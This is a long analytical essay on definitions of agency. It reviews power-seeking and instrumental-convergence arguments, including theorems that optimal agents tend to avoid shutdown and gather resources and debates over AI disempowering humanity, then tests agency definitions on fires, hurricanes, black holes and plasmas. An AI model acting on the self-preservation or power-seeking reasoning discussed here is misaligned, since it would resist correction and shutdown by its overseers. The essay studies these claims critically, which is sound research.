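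*Mind Everywhere* (2026) gives a more practical defence. It accepts that natural selection fully explains many adaptations, and that processes such as homeostasis may need no talk of agency. It argues that a broader idea of goal-directedness is still worth having because it leads to experiments that other approaches don't explain or extend as well. This is a good defence because researchers can check whether the experiments work and whether people without the idea would have thought of them. Bourrat and Barron agree that thinking in terms of goals can suggest hypotheses, but they warn that it can also mislead. For example, biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and so overlooked how much the workers control her.

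DiFrisco and Gawne ask for claims that researchers can test by changing one thing and observing the effect on another. The causal definition meets this standard better than most, but it may not help those who see agency in all life. The mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it. If it keeps doing so until it starves, it hasn't adapted to the effects of its swimming. Natural selection will remove such mutants over many generations, so the population adapts even though the individual doesn't. At least for this behaviour, the test supports DiFrisco and Gawne's view that selection provides the explanation.

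## Whether having a goal leads to gathering resources

The goal-based definitions allow something to be an agent without gathering resources, but people and animals do gather them while pursuing their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom explain this by pointing out that resources help with almost any goal. If that is the whole explanation, gathering is a symptom of agency, as fever is a symptom of infection. Fever is evidence of infection but doesn't define it, because some infections don't cause fever and some fevers have other causes. How strongly gathering indicates agency depends on how reliably goals lead to gathering.

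### The informal argument

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay running and to raise money, although its goal mentions neither. In its simplest form, the argument behind this takes one line to prove. Suppose a new resource adds to the policies an agent can follow, so that the old set $\Pi_1$ lies inside the new set $\Pi_2$. If the old policies are still available and worth as much as before, then

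$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

A free resource can't make an agent worse off if the agent can ignore it, but it may not make the agent better off either. For example, a free piano doesn't help someone who has no use for one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which states this as an inequality, adds that acquiring resources in practice takes time and can provoke other people. It concludes only that resources are useful for some objectives in some environments.

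An agent with several goals may also turn down a resource that would help with one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which needs much more support than the claim that agents tend to gather some resources. His example applies to the weaker claim too.

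### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the informal argument precise enough to prove things about it. The paper uses a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. The agent's goal is its reward function $R$. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect when it starts in state $s$.

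The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there on average, over some distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

In a small example, an agent at a fork can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can't come back. Shutdown is a single permanent state. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

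| Where the agent is | Power, for a very patient agent | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | The average of one random reward |
| Left-hand room | 7/12 | Half the time it can stay in the better state (2/3 on average), and otherwise it does best to alternate (1/2 on average) |
| Right-hand room | 2/3 | The average of the better of two random rewards |

The right-hand room therefore gives the most power, but not every agent should go there. With these random rewards, shutting down is the best choice for a very patient agent about 24% of the time.

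### What the theorem assumes

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. To avoid that, Turner and colleagues compared each reward function with the others that assign the same rewards to different states. If both left-hand states have a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, the agent should go left. If the rewards of the two rooms are swapped, it should go right. The right-hand room contains a copy of everything the agent can do in the left-hand room, plus other options. So every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, and at least as many favour right as left. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions in this sense in their theorem.

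The proof applies only if the options after one action contain an exact copy of the options after the other, once some pairs of states have swapped labels, and the agent has no other way into either set of states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, the copying condition applies only to the states or cycles where the agent could end up, not to the routes there. That version covers the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's score.

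The choice that gives an agent more power can still be the wrong one. In another example from the paper, one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final states, and a second road leads more directly to two of the three. The first road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is better only if the third state is the best one, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, it is a detour.

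Turner and colleagues proved that agents tend to keep their options open if they act optimally in a finite world and can see exactly what state they are in. They conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The theorem therefore gives much more direct support to the claim that agents tend to preserve themselves than to the claim that they tend to grow.

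Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this result, the danger from power-seeking machines has an easy remedy. If we instead say that a sensible agent would care little which sheep-counting state it was in, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

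The second answer seems right, and it reveals an assumption in the theorem. The number of options depends on how the modeller describes the world. If each state included a log of the buttons the agent had pressed, a machine that was shut down but still had working buttons would have as many possible futures as a running one. Shutdown seems to leave fewer options only because the modeller assumed that nobody's goals concern the buttons.

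Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a more favourable but still limited result. He drops rewards at each step and gives an agent random preferences over final outcomes. If one choice leaves open every prospect that another does and adds at least one more, the agent is more likely to take it. The agent may even accept some risk of a bad outcome to gain those extra prospects. But real choices usually close some prospects while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with random preferences will do.

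His proof uses two kinds of power. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Chance of satisfaction if it rules one out | Chance of satisfaction if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine of the ten outcomes satisfy it | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: only one outcome satisfies it | 1/9 | 1/4 |

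The easy-to-please agent wants protection and the hard-to-please agent wants reach, so neither choice simply offers "more power". Tarsney thinks the general argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit both kinds, than for agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also tested the idea on agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow found some convergent goals but didn't count power among them.

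### A policy that can't plan

Alex Turner, who led the work on the theorem, used it to question Kumar and Kokotajlo's idea, called P₂B, that all these subgoals amount to planning to plan better. An optimal policy could be a fixed table that lists one action for every state. Such a table does no planning and never changes, but the theorem still applies to it, so an agent following the table will tend to stay in existence and keep its options open.

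The reply was that, under P₂B, anything that acts like a planner is a planner. If the table's actions put it in a better position to reach the goal an observer would ascribe to it, it is planning better in the relevant sense. P₂B still holds on this reading, but "planning" then includes something that involves no thought.

By Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency, the table is not an agent, because it would keep making the same moves if their effects changed. Whoever calculated the table would be the agent. So power-seeking behaviour can outlast the reasoning that produced it, and an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether a goal still guides it.

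In the discussion below *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac, who wrote the post, says that being an agent is mainly a way to use power, not a source of it. A dog pursues goals, but this doesn't make it dangerous. Veedrac thinks power comes from how thoroughly something searches for good results. Richard Ngo objected that agency is hard to separate from this search, because a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The dog example still shows that something can have goals for its whole life and accumulate very little.

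### Does it depend on how the system reasons?

Turner later moved away from optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the result depends on whether changing some setting redirects a system's choices. One of its examples is a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6 that picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't weigh the options, but it picks B at five of its six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks A, however many more outcomes B offers, because changing the setting can't redirect it.

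In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner used this to argue against the claim that power-seeking is a fact about possible plans, whatever the AI is like. Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, had given the best-known version of that claim. He imagines picking a random plan that would succeed at something extremely ambitious, such as copying a human brain into a computer, with short plans more likely to be picked than long ones. He holds that carrying out the plan would almost certainly kill everyone.

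Turner first replies that Bensinger's claim differs from Bostrom's, because it concerns most *successful plans* for one goal rather than most *goals*. He also replies that both arguments depend on what he calls psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system chooses its next action. Suppose the best plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has a 70% chance. That difference of 20 percentage points is a fact about the world, but whether a system gives up the 20 points for the sake of safety depends on how it chooses. Drawing plans at random, with a preference for short ones, is also a way of choosing.

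One commenter thought "psychology" was a misleading word, since Turner seemed to mean a probability distribution over policies rather than anything about a system's inner workings. In the same discussion, someone defended the original claim with an analogy. A person who closes a sliding door between two containers of gas will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side. A fast enough device could do it by tracking the particles and opening and closing the door at the right moments, but the best short explanation of why an ordinary person fails is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. The defender suggested that "most successful plans are dangerous" might explain an AI disaster in the same way, but claimed only that Turner had not ruled this out. Turner answered that one still can't blame the set of programs itself and exonerate the process that selects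 from it.

Counting arrangements predicts how a gas behaves because collisions carry its particles through nearly every arrangement without favouring any. Training doesn't pick programs that way, because developers choose the data and rewards and reject systems that behave badly in tests. These choices may not make the systems safe, but they mean we can't determine what the systems will do by counting plans. Counting reward functions has the same limitation, as Turner and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that designers usually try to specify a good one.

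### When gathering serves a goal

Even an agent that cares about nothing except its goal has to decide when to stop gathering and use what it has. Suppose it holds one unit of some resource, which grows by 10% each period as long as the agent doesn't spend it. After 20 periods it has

$$1.1^{20} \approx 6.73 \text{ units}.$$

Now suppose that each period also carries a 12% chance of losing everything. The chance of getting through all 20 is $0.88^{20}$, or about 7.8%, so the expected amount is

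$$(1.1 \times 0.88)^{20} = 0.968^{20} \approx 0.52 \text{ units}.$$

The agent would do better to spend its one unit immediately. Waiting raises the expected amount only if $(1+g)(1-p) > 1$, where $g$ is the growth rate and $p$ is the risk of loss. With 10% growth, the risk must be below about 9.1%. Impatience has the same effect as risk. An agent that values each period 10% less than the one before should spend immediately even with no risk of loss, since $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$.

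So far the goal has benefited equally from every unit. Other goals give different answers.

| What the goal needs | At 5% risk per period | At 12% risk per period |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit equally useful | Wait: 2.41 expected after 20 periods, against 1 now | Spend: 0.52 against 1 now |
| As much as possible, but value rises with the square root of the amount | Spend: 0.93 against 1 now | Spend: 0.20 against 1 now |
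| Exactly one unit | Spend: success is certain now | Spend: success is certain now |
| At least five units | Wait 17 periods: 42% chance, against none now | Wait 17 periods: 11% chance, against none now |

The last row fits Kokotajlo's cargo analogy, in which an agent stores its goal and concentrates on gathering. He made that claim about sufficiently difficult goals, and an agent with such a goal should gather even at very poor odds because it has nothing to lose by waiting. Gathering can also make later gathering safer. If the 12% risk fell to 2% after the first three periods, waiting would be worth about 3.25 units to the agent in the first row.

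Turner and colleagues mention a precedent from economics, a related body of results called turnpike theory. It studies when the best plans for different ends share the same path of accumulation for most of the way, as drivers with different destinations may use the same motorway. The plans eventually have to diverge because their ends differ.

### The procrastination paradox

Without the risk and the deadline, the agent in the first row never has a reason to spend, because it can always get 10% more by waiting one more period. If it follows this reasoning every time, it falls into the procrastination paradox, where it waits forever and achieves nothing, which is worse than spending at any time.

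Kumar and Kokotajlo considered this objection to P₂B. They answered that planning to plan better is only the subgoal that almost all goals share, and that a planner should take an obvious action that leads directly to its goal whenever there is one. They thought realistic planners could gather resources while watching for such opportunities.

That works if opportunities are rare, but in the savings example the agent can spend in every period, and waiting always looks better. An agent that maximises the expected amount would still wait if there were a small risk of losing everything. At a risk of 5% a period, the expected amount after 200 periods is about 6,700 units, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 28,500. The agent stops only if the resource runs out, a deadline approaches or extra units eventually become less useful to it. In practice at least one of these is nearly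 always true, but each depends on the particular goal or environment, so we can't tell from the general argument for gathering when the gathering should end.

### Upkeep and unlimited growth

An animal eats enough to stay alive and active, with some energy in reserve, and then stops because more food would slow it down. It is much safer to predict that an agent will maintain itself like this than that it will grow without limit, because almost every goal that takes time requires the agent to last that long. The exceptions are goals that an agent can achieve by destroying itself, as a missile does.

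How much an agent gathers for safety alone depends on how risky or difficult gathering is. Suppose an animal has an 8% chance of starving in winter, and each extra week's food in its store halves that chance. The first week's food lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, the second by 2 and the fifth by only a quarter of a point. If collecting a week's food always carries a 1% chance of meeting a predator, the animal should stop after about three weeks' worth. But an agent that could gather without risk or effort, and had nothing else to do, would have a reason to continue forever, since every addition would make it slightly safer. The animal stops because gathering is dangerous, so an agent that finds safer or easier ways to gather may go on for much longer.

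In one account of self-sustaining patterns, a protocell replaces its parts and needs only upkeep, which most goals also require. In the other, Kokotajlo's chain reactions spread to acquire more resources. Whether a goal calls for that depends on how much the goal can use, how risky it is to wait, and how others respond.

### When a subgoal becomes a final goal

All of this assumes that an agent gathers resources to serve some other goal. But as Ngo suggested, a system may come to want resources for their own sake if gaining them was rewarded while it was learning.

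Thorstad describes a game-playing agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value collecting keys as well. When the researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to cut down trees as fast as it could in a place where they were abundant, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest.

Thorstad doubts that this would happen to systems with much broader training. When he described the key-hoarding strategy to the language model GPT-4o, it rejected it as counterproductive. That answer shows the model could recognise the mistake when someone described it, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do after training that rewarded hoarding. His point about breadth is better, because an agent that often trained in places with few chests and too many keys would have a reason to learn the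 difference.

Hunger shows how selection can produce both a desire and a limit on it. Wanting food has helped animals have descendants, though as far as anyone can tell, they don't eat for that purpose. Animals that never stopped eating would have been slow and easy to catch, so selection also favored hunger that stops once an animal has eaten enough. The key collector had no such limit because collecting too many keys had never harmed it in training. Whether a learned desire for resources leads to upkeep or to unlimited growth may therefore depend on whether excess was ever harmful during training.

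Selection also affects which agents an observer is likely to notice. Suppose that 99 agents out of 100 keep what they have and one reinvests everything safely at 10% a period. If all 100 start with equal resources, the one that reinvests holds more than half of the total after 50 periods. Someone who studied only the largest holdings would conclude that agents accumulate resources, although 99 of these 100 do not.

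## Flames, hurricanes and other test cases

A forest fire also uses the resources it gathers to gather more. As it burns fuel, the heat dries and lights the fuel next to it. If this is enough to make something an agent, the fire is an agent. Most writers on agency want to count a bacterium as an agent but not a fire, and they have proposed several ways to distinguish the two.

Part of the difficulty is that "self-sustaining" is ambiguous. Liu (2020), in *On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system*, notes that it can mean either that no higher entity intervenes or that the system regenerates all its components. A forest fire is self-sustaining in the first sense, since nobody has to tend it, but not in the second, because it produces more flame without regenerating the trees it burns.

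### Moving a hurricane to another warm sea

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how much a system loses when its information about its surroundings is scrambled, and they give their judgments on three cases. Swapping rocks between fields makes them no more likely to crumble within a year. Swapping hurricanes between patches of warm summer ocean under cool air barely changes how well they hold together over the next hour. But swapping food-storing birds between forests causes more of them to die within the year. Unlike a rock, a hurricane needs a constant supply of free energy. Any warm sea can provide that energy, so information about one particular sea helps the hurricane very little.

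The timescales make this comparison less fair than it looks. Over an hour the birds would lose nothing either, and over a year every hurricane would be gone with or without the swap, so several days would be a better test for hurricanes. The conclusion would probably still hold, because the winds that steer a hurricane are part of its surroundings and would carry a swapped-in hurricane along the same track.

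Forest fires are harder to exclude as agents because their fuel is patchy. Suppose that half of the forests in a group have burned in the north and half in the south, and each fire is now in the unburned part. A fire's position carries one bit of information about where the fuel is. If the fires were swapped at random between forests but kept their positions, about half would land on ash and go out. The bit is therefore valuable to the fire, much as the memory of a food store is valuable to a bird.

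Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure, which counts only the information a system picks up over time, correctly excluded an ice cube in a freezer. But it doesn't seem to exclude the fire, because where the fire burns next depends on where the fuel is, and a fire that spread regardless of where the fuel was would die sooner. Conversely, information is no more useful to a bacterium in a uniformly rich broth than it is to a hurricane. The same is true of the simulated forager in a rich field.

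### One activity or several

In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) looks instead at what a system can do to keep itself going. Atoms and rocks are stable because breaking them up takes energy, and they last in isolation. A candle flame would go out in isolation, but it helps to maintain the conditions it needs. It stays hot enough to burn, melts the wax, vaporises the wax in the wick, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes waste. Bickhard calls this self-maintenance.

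A candle flame "can only do one thing—burn", so it can't switch to another activity when the wax runs out. A bacterium, by contrast, keeps swimming when it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium changes what it does to keep maintaining itself. This distinction fits the intuition in *Living systems* that a candle flame isn't trying to preserve itself when it consumes wax.

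The weak point is that it's unclear what counts as another activity. A forest fire may burn along the ground in damp weather and move between treetops in a dry wind. Its behaviour changes with conditions, and the change helps it spread. Bickhard could answer that the fire doesn't detect anything or select between options. But the bacterium's detecting and selecting are chemical reactions too, so he would need to explain how they differ from the fire's.

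A mutant bacterium can swim away from food because one set of molecules responds to sugar, another turns the tail, and the link between them could have worked the other way round. No mutant fire could avoid dry wood, because the dryness that changes the fire's behaviour is also what makes the wood burn. On this reading, a fire lacks options, and a system has them if its response to a condition depends on machinery that could have produced a different response.

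### Burning through the gradient

Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi, in *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, describe self-organising processes as "intrinsically self-destroying". Such a process forms by speeding up the flow of energy through it, and the faster flow sooner removes the difference that drives it.

Suppose someone turns off the heat under a pan when the temperature difference across the liquid is four times the minimum for convection. If conduction alone would shrink the difference with a time constant of 60 minutes, it would reach the minimum after

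$$60 \ln 4 \approx 83 \text{ minutes}.$$

If convection carries heat three times as fast, the difference reaches the minimum after only 28 minutes, and the pattern disappears.

An organism also uses self-organising processes, but it has to keep them slower than they would run on their own. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) express this as a difference between terminal and target-directed processes. A terminal process, such as sugar dissolving in tea, runs until it can go no further in that direction. A target-directed process does work to reach or hold a state that its surroundings would not otherwise produce, as when someone puts on a coat to keep warm.

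Deacon's model of how the second could come from the first is the "autogen", in which two processes each stop the other from running to its end. A set of molecules speed up one another's production, and one by-product assembles into a shell. The shell keeps the molecules together but cuts off their ingredients, so the reaction stops before using them all up. If something breaks the shell where ingredients are available, the reaction restarts and builds another.

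Organisms can exhaust their food. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of lichen. Three years later only 42 were left. A convection cell over a stove doesn't exhaust its supply of heat as long as the stove stays on. Whether a system destroys its own supply depends partly on how fast something else replenishes it.

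Deacon's argument is stronger as a claim about the ability to slow down. Some bacteria form spores when food runs out, and a spore can survive for years with almost no metabolism. Some fires in northern peat also slow down, smouldering under the snow all winter and flaring up again in spring. But snow and soil slow the fire by limiting its air, whereas a bacterium builds the spore itself, so where the limit comes from matters more than the rate of dissipation.

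In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object that the autogen replaces one extreme with another. A purely dissipative structure runs as fast as it can, while an autogen tends to become inert until something disturbs it. They also argue that the maximum entropy production principle can't yet distinguish organisms from convection cells, since it assigns both the same goal.

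They propose that purposeful behaviour should make the body's processes measurably less predictable. They admit this is speculative. The proposal would also need a way to tell purposeful fluctuations from ordinary ones, since flames also flicker unpredictably.

### Who makes the constraints

Mossio and Bich, whom López-Díaz and Gershenson follow on this point, ask where the standard for a system's success comes from. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all hold steady, but an engineer chose the thermostat's target, whereas a cell's standard comes from its own organisational closure. A flame does not produce the candle's wick, just as a convection cell does not produce the pan around it.

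Deacon and colleagues give the example of the Old Faithful geyser, which erupts on a regular schedule because something like feedback keeps its temperature and pressure within limits. But the eruptions don't help maintain the rock formation that makes them regular. By contrast, when a body regulates its blood pressure, it helps keep itself alive.

The hurricane is a more awkward case. A ring of tall cloud around the eye channels the rising air and would decay if air stopped rising there. Each parcel of air passes through in hours, while the ring can last for days. Like an enzyme in a cell, the ring outlasts the process it channels but depends on it. A supporter of closure can reply that a cell has thousands of constraints that make one another, while the hurricane has very few. This is true, but the test then depends on how many constraints are enough.

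Asking about constraints is still an improvement on asking whether processes form a loop. Water forms a loop when it evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back, but few people would call the water cycle an agent. The cycle mostly doesn't produce the mountains and river basins that channel it. *A Tale of Two Principles* (Guénin--Carlut, 2026) describes closure of constraints as a later and more precise version of Varela's idea that an organisation produces itself.

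Deacon and colleagues think that theories of self-production assume the hardest part, regulation, when they should explain it. If a cell's contents double, its surface has to grow by about 59% to keep the same shape, so the cell must make membrane at the right rate. This criticism matters more for explaining how life began than for classifying a hurricane, which has no such rate to regulate.

### Planning and the list of resources

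Kokotajlo's original definition requires a planner, which excludes fires but also excludes the bacterium, whose fixed responses put it at level 1 of his ranking. His broader definition drops this requirement and so includes the bacterium.

Whether the definition also includes fires depends on what counts as an instrumental resource. Kokotajlo used fire only as a comparison, but free energy is useful for almost any goal, so it is hard to justify leaving it off the list. A forest fire qualifies if free energy is on the list, but without free energy, a bacterium has to qualify through the data it collects, since it has no money or political power. Requiring data collection would still include the bacterium and might exclude the fire, but it would bring back Kolchinsky and Wolpert's problem of deciding what counts as information.

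### The cases side by side

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that the researchers behind a definition gave or clearly implied. The other verdicts are inferred from the definitions. A question mark means the answer depends on a choice the definition leaves open.

| Definition | Rock | Convection cell | Candle flame | Forest fire | Hurricane | Black hole | Bead tree | Dormant spore | Virus | Bacterium |
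|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic definition of life | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Resource loop with a planner | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Any resource loop that spreads | No | No | No | ? | ? | ? | No | No | ? | Yes |
| Uses information to keep existing | No* | No* | No | ? | No* | No | No | ? | ? | Yes* |
| Free energy principle, broad form | ? | Yes | ? | No | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
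| Reproduces and performs a work cycle | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Individual, source of interaction, own norm | No | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No | No | Yes* |
| Switches activities to maintain itself | No | No | No* | No | No | No | ? | ? | ? | Yes* |
| Limits its own dissipation | No | No* | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No* | Yes* |
| Anticipates, using parts it maintains | No | No | No* | No | No* | No | No | ? | No | ? |
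| Optimising system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Intentional stance is useful | No | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No | No | Yes |
| Adapts if its actions have new effects | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The rock fails almost every test because it does nothing to preserve itself. The convection cell passes only the physical and mathematical tests. It regains its pattern after being stirred, but it can't find more heat, reproduce or change its activity to suit its needs.

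Kauffman's definition requires an agent to reproduce and to carry out a work cycle. His example of a work cycle in the Edge piece is a bacterium turning its tail. A hurricane doesn't qualify because it doesn't produce more hurricanes, although its air goes through something like the cycle of Kauffman's heat engine. The air takes in heat from the sea at about 300 K, expands as it rises, loses heat at about 200 K and warms again as it sinks. An ideal engine between those temperatures could turn a third of the heat into work. A forest fire does produce more fires whenever its sparks land on dry ground, but it has no cycle that brings it back to its starting state.

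Dormant spores are a problem for definitions that depend only on what a system is doing at present. A spore takes in almost no free energy, so by the thermodynamic definition it isn't alive, though the bacterium was alive before and may be again. It can also detect nutrients and become active again, an ability that makes no difference to its survival over an hour but may determine whether it survives over ten years.

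A virus can be considered as a particle or as an infection. The particle does nothing outside a cell, but the infection takes over a cell's materials, makes more particles and spreads to other cells, which fits the broad version of Kokotajlo's loop very well. Some viruses that infect bacteria switch between lying dormant in the host's DNA and multiplying, depending on the host's condition, though they still rely on the host's machinery to do this.

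The broad form of the free energy principle requires little more than a boundary and a set of usual states. The forest fire has no usual state to return to. A candle flame does, but it has no clear boundary, as Bickhard points out, and neither does a hurricane. The stricter form, which requires a system to model the future, would exclude nearly everything in the table except the bacterium.

The causal test in the last row excludes all the flames and storms, but it also excludes the bacterium, since only its population adapts. The planning test excludes the bacterium too. Separating fires from bacteria therefore requires one of the definitions in the middle of the table, and most of those have trouble with at least one case.

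### The bead tree

Of the non-living systems in the table, the bead tree is the best candidate for an agent. It moves towards the current that holds it together, which people would call feeding in an animal, and it re-forms after damage, which they would call healing.

The tree repairs only its arrangement and doesn't make new beads, so it doesn't sustain itself in Liu's second sense. A supporter of closure would also point out that the experimenters supplied the electrode, the ring and the voltage. That alone doesn't settle whether the tree sustains itself, since bacteria also depend on things they don't make, such as the Sun or sugar.

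A better test is whether a decoy can fool the system. *E. coli* swims towards certain molecules that it can't digest, because they fit the same receptors as food. It can make this mistake because its sensing is separate from its feeding. The bead tree has no separate signal that stands for the current. The electrical forces that move it come from the same voltage that drives the current, so a decoy can't attract it.

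This test doesn't identify agents by itself, because a thermostat passes it too. A lamp under a thermostat can make it misread the room's temperature, but the thermostat does nothing to maintain itself. The bacterium can be wrong and also helps to maintain itself, while the bead tree helps to maintain itself but can't be wrong about anything. That difference is probably the best reason to count the bacterium, but not the tree, as an agent.

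Some evidence also suggests that structures like the tree follow the current even when it harms them. The nanotube chains, for example, at first kept drawing currents that destroyed them. Researchers could test the bead tree by making it tend to break up in the high-current stretch of the ring. If the tree kept going there, its movement would follow the current rather than help it survive. Bacteria also swim into traps, so the most informative result would be if some trees avoided the place after repeated breaks.

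### The black-hole test

*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a post by Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, splits agency into four features. A commenter on the post suggested a rule of thumb for testing definitions of agency, which is to ask whether they would class a black hole as an agent. The commenter thought that black holes tend to meet definitions based on optimisation or compression, but wasn't sure whether the fault lay in the definitions or in people's intuitions.

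The test is a hard one for accounts of agents as gatherers. A black hole has a sharp boundary, lasts an extremely long time and takes in whatever comes too close. In a uniform cloud of gas its mass $M$ grows roughly as

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = kM^2,$$

where $k$ depends on the gas. Doubling its mass quadruples its intake, so it gathers mass and thereby gathers more, faster than any fire. If mass and energy count as resources, the broad version of Kokotajlo's loop seems to let it in.

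There are two good reasons not to count a black hole as an agent. First, it doesn't need what it takes in, since one with the mass of the Sun would last about $10^{67}$ years without any intake. It therefore fails any definition that requires a system to depend on its intake, including the thermodynamic one. Second, its intake only adds to its mass, whereas a bacterium uses its food to repair itself and move.

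Whether a black hole fits Flint's definition depends on how one counts its states. Matter can fall in from a vast number of starting arrangements, and the resulting black hole settles into a state that physicists can describe by its mass, spin and electric charge. If one counts only those three quantities, the target looks tiny and the basin enormous. Entropy also counts the hidden arrangements. A star like the Sun has an entropy of roughly $10^{58}\,k$, and a black hole of the same mass has about $10^{77}\,k$. On that count the target is far larger than the basin, and Flint can exclude black holes for the same reason that he can exclude death.

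The commenter was replying to someone who defined an agent as a persistent boundary with an interior that is partly independent of the outside. On that view a rock isn't an agent, because a push on its surface passes straight through and so it has no real interior. The commenter objected that one can draw a boundary around the rock's surface like any other. The definition's defender replied that a rock is all boundary, and speculated that a black hole might be an agent that acts only on its inside. Counting black holes as agents seems to weaken the definition too much, because "agent" then means little more than a thing with a complicated inside.

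A definition can exclude black holes and still include candle flames, as the thermodynamic definition does. Black holes are counterexamples to definitions based on growth or persistence, and flames are counterexamples to those based on dissipation, so a definition should be tested against both.

### Dusty plasmas

In July 2026, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues proposed a new non-living candidate in *Life as Plasmas*. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas containing small solid grains. The grains pick up charge and repel one another, but a steady flow of plasma onto them can make them attract one another at intermediate distances. They then form strings and, according to earlier work, helices. The helices channel the plasma flow that holds them together, and they fall apart at once if it stops.

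Hinrichs and colleagues argue that these plasmas show closure of constraints without any biology. They claim that the plasmas meet every condition for minimal physical autonomy, but not that the plasmas are alive. The structures keep traces of their past, for example by melting and freezing at different pressures, but they have no genes or other record that offspring could copy. Hinrichs and colleagues suggest testing for such a record by putting a particular sequence of defects into a filament and seeing whether a new filament inherits it and gathers energy differently as a result.

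The paper's evidence for closure is weaker than its main claim. One of its measures is roughly

$$\Phi = \frac{I(\text{own past};\ \text{own future})}{I(\text{surroundings' past};\ \text{own future})},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, with a penalty for systems that are cut off from their surroundings. A high value means that the system's own past is the better guide to its future. The researchers tried their measures on two simulations, a convection pattern and a chemical pattern that maintains and copies itself. Neither was a plasma.

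| Measure | Convection pattern | Self-maintaining pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the energy supply preserves (normalised) | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Share of prediction from the system's own past | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Response to noise | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The first and third measures differed between the two patterns in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted, and the second barely differed. The researchers concluded that they had been measuring how active a pattern was, and they don't claim to have measured a difference in closure. That is an honest reading, but it means the case for the plasmas rests on a description of how they work, which would also fit a hurricane quite well.

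Another limitation stated in the paper is that laboratory plasmas depend on an outside voltage and gas flow. Plasmas in space might confine themselves, but nobody has shown this. For now, much like the bead tree, a dusty plasma is further evidence that non-biological matter can help to maintain its own form, but it doesn't yet show that such matter can respond to its surroundings in a way that could be wrong.

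### Degrees of agency

The many borderline cases suggest that agency may come in degrees. Bickhard describes autonomy as a graded hierarchy with self-maintaining systems such as the candle flame at the bottom, and López-Díaz and Gershenson want to replace all-or-nothing verdicts with a profile of measurements. The origin of life also supports a graded view, because if cells developed gradually from simpler chemistry, adding or removing one molecule is unlikely to have turned a non-agent into an agent.

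Most of these proposals were meant to exclude flames, but a graded definition doesn't have to. If a candle has a little agency, critics can no longer object that a theory counts candles as agents, because its supporters can reply that candles are agents only to a very slight degree. DiFrisco and Gawne's comparison with the wingless ancestors of birds applies here too.

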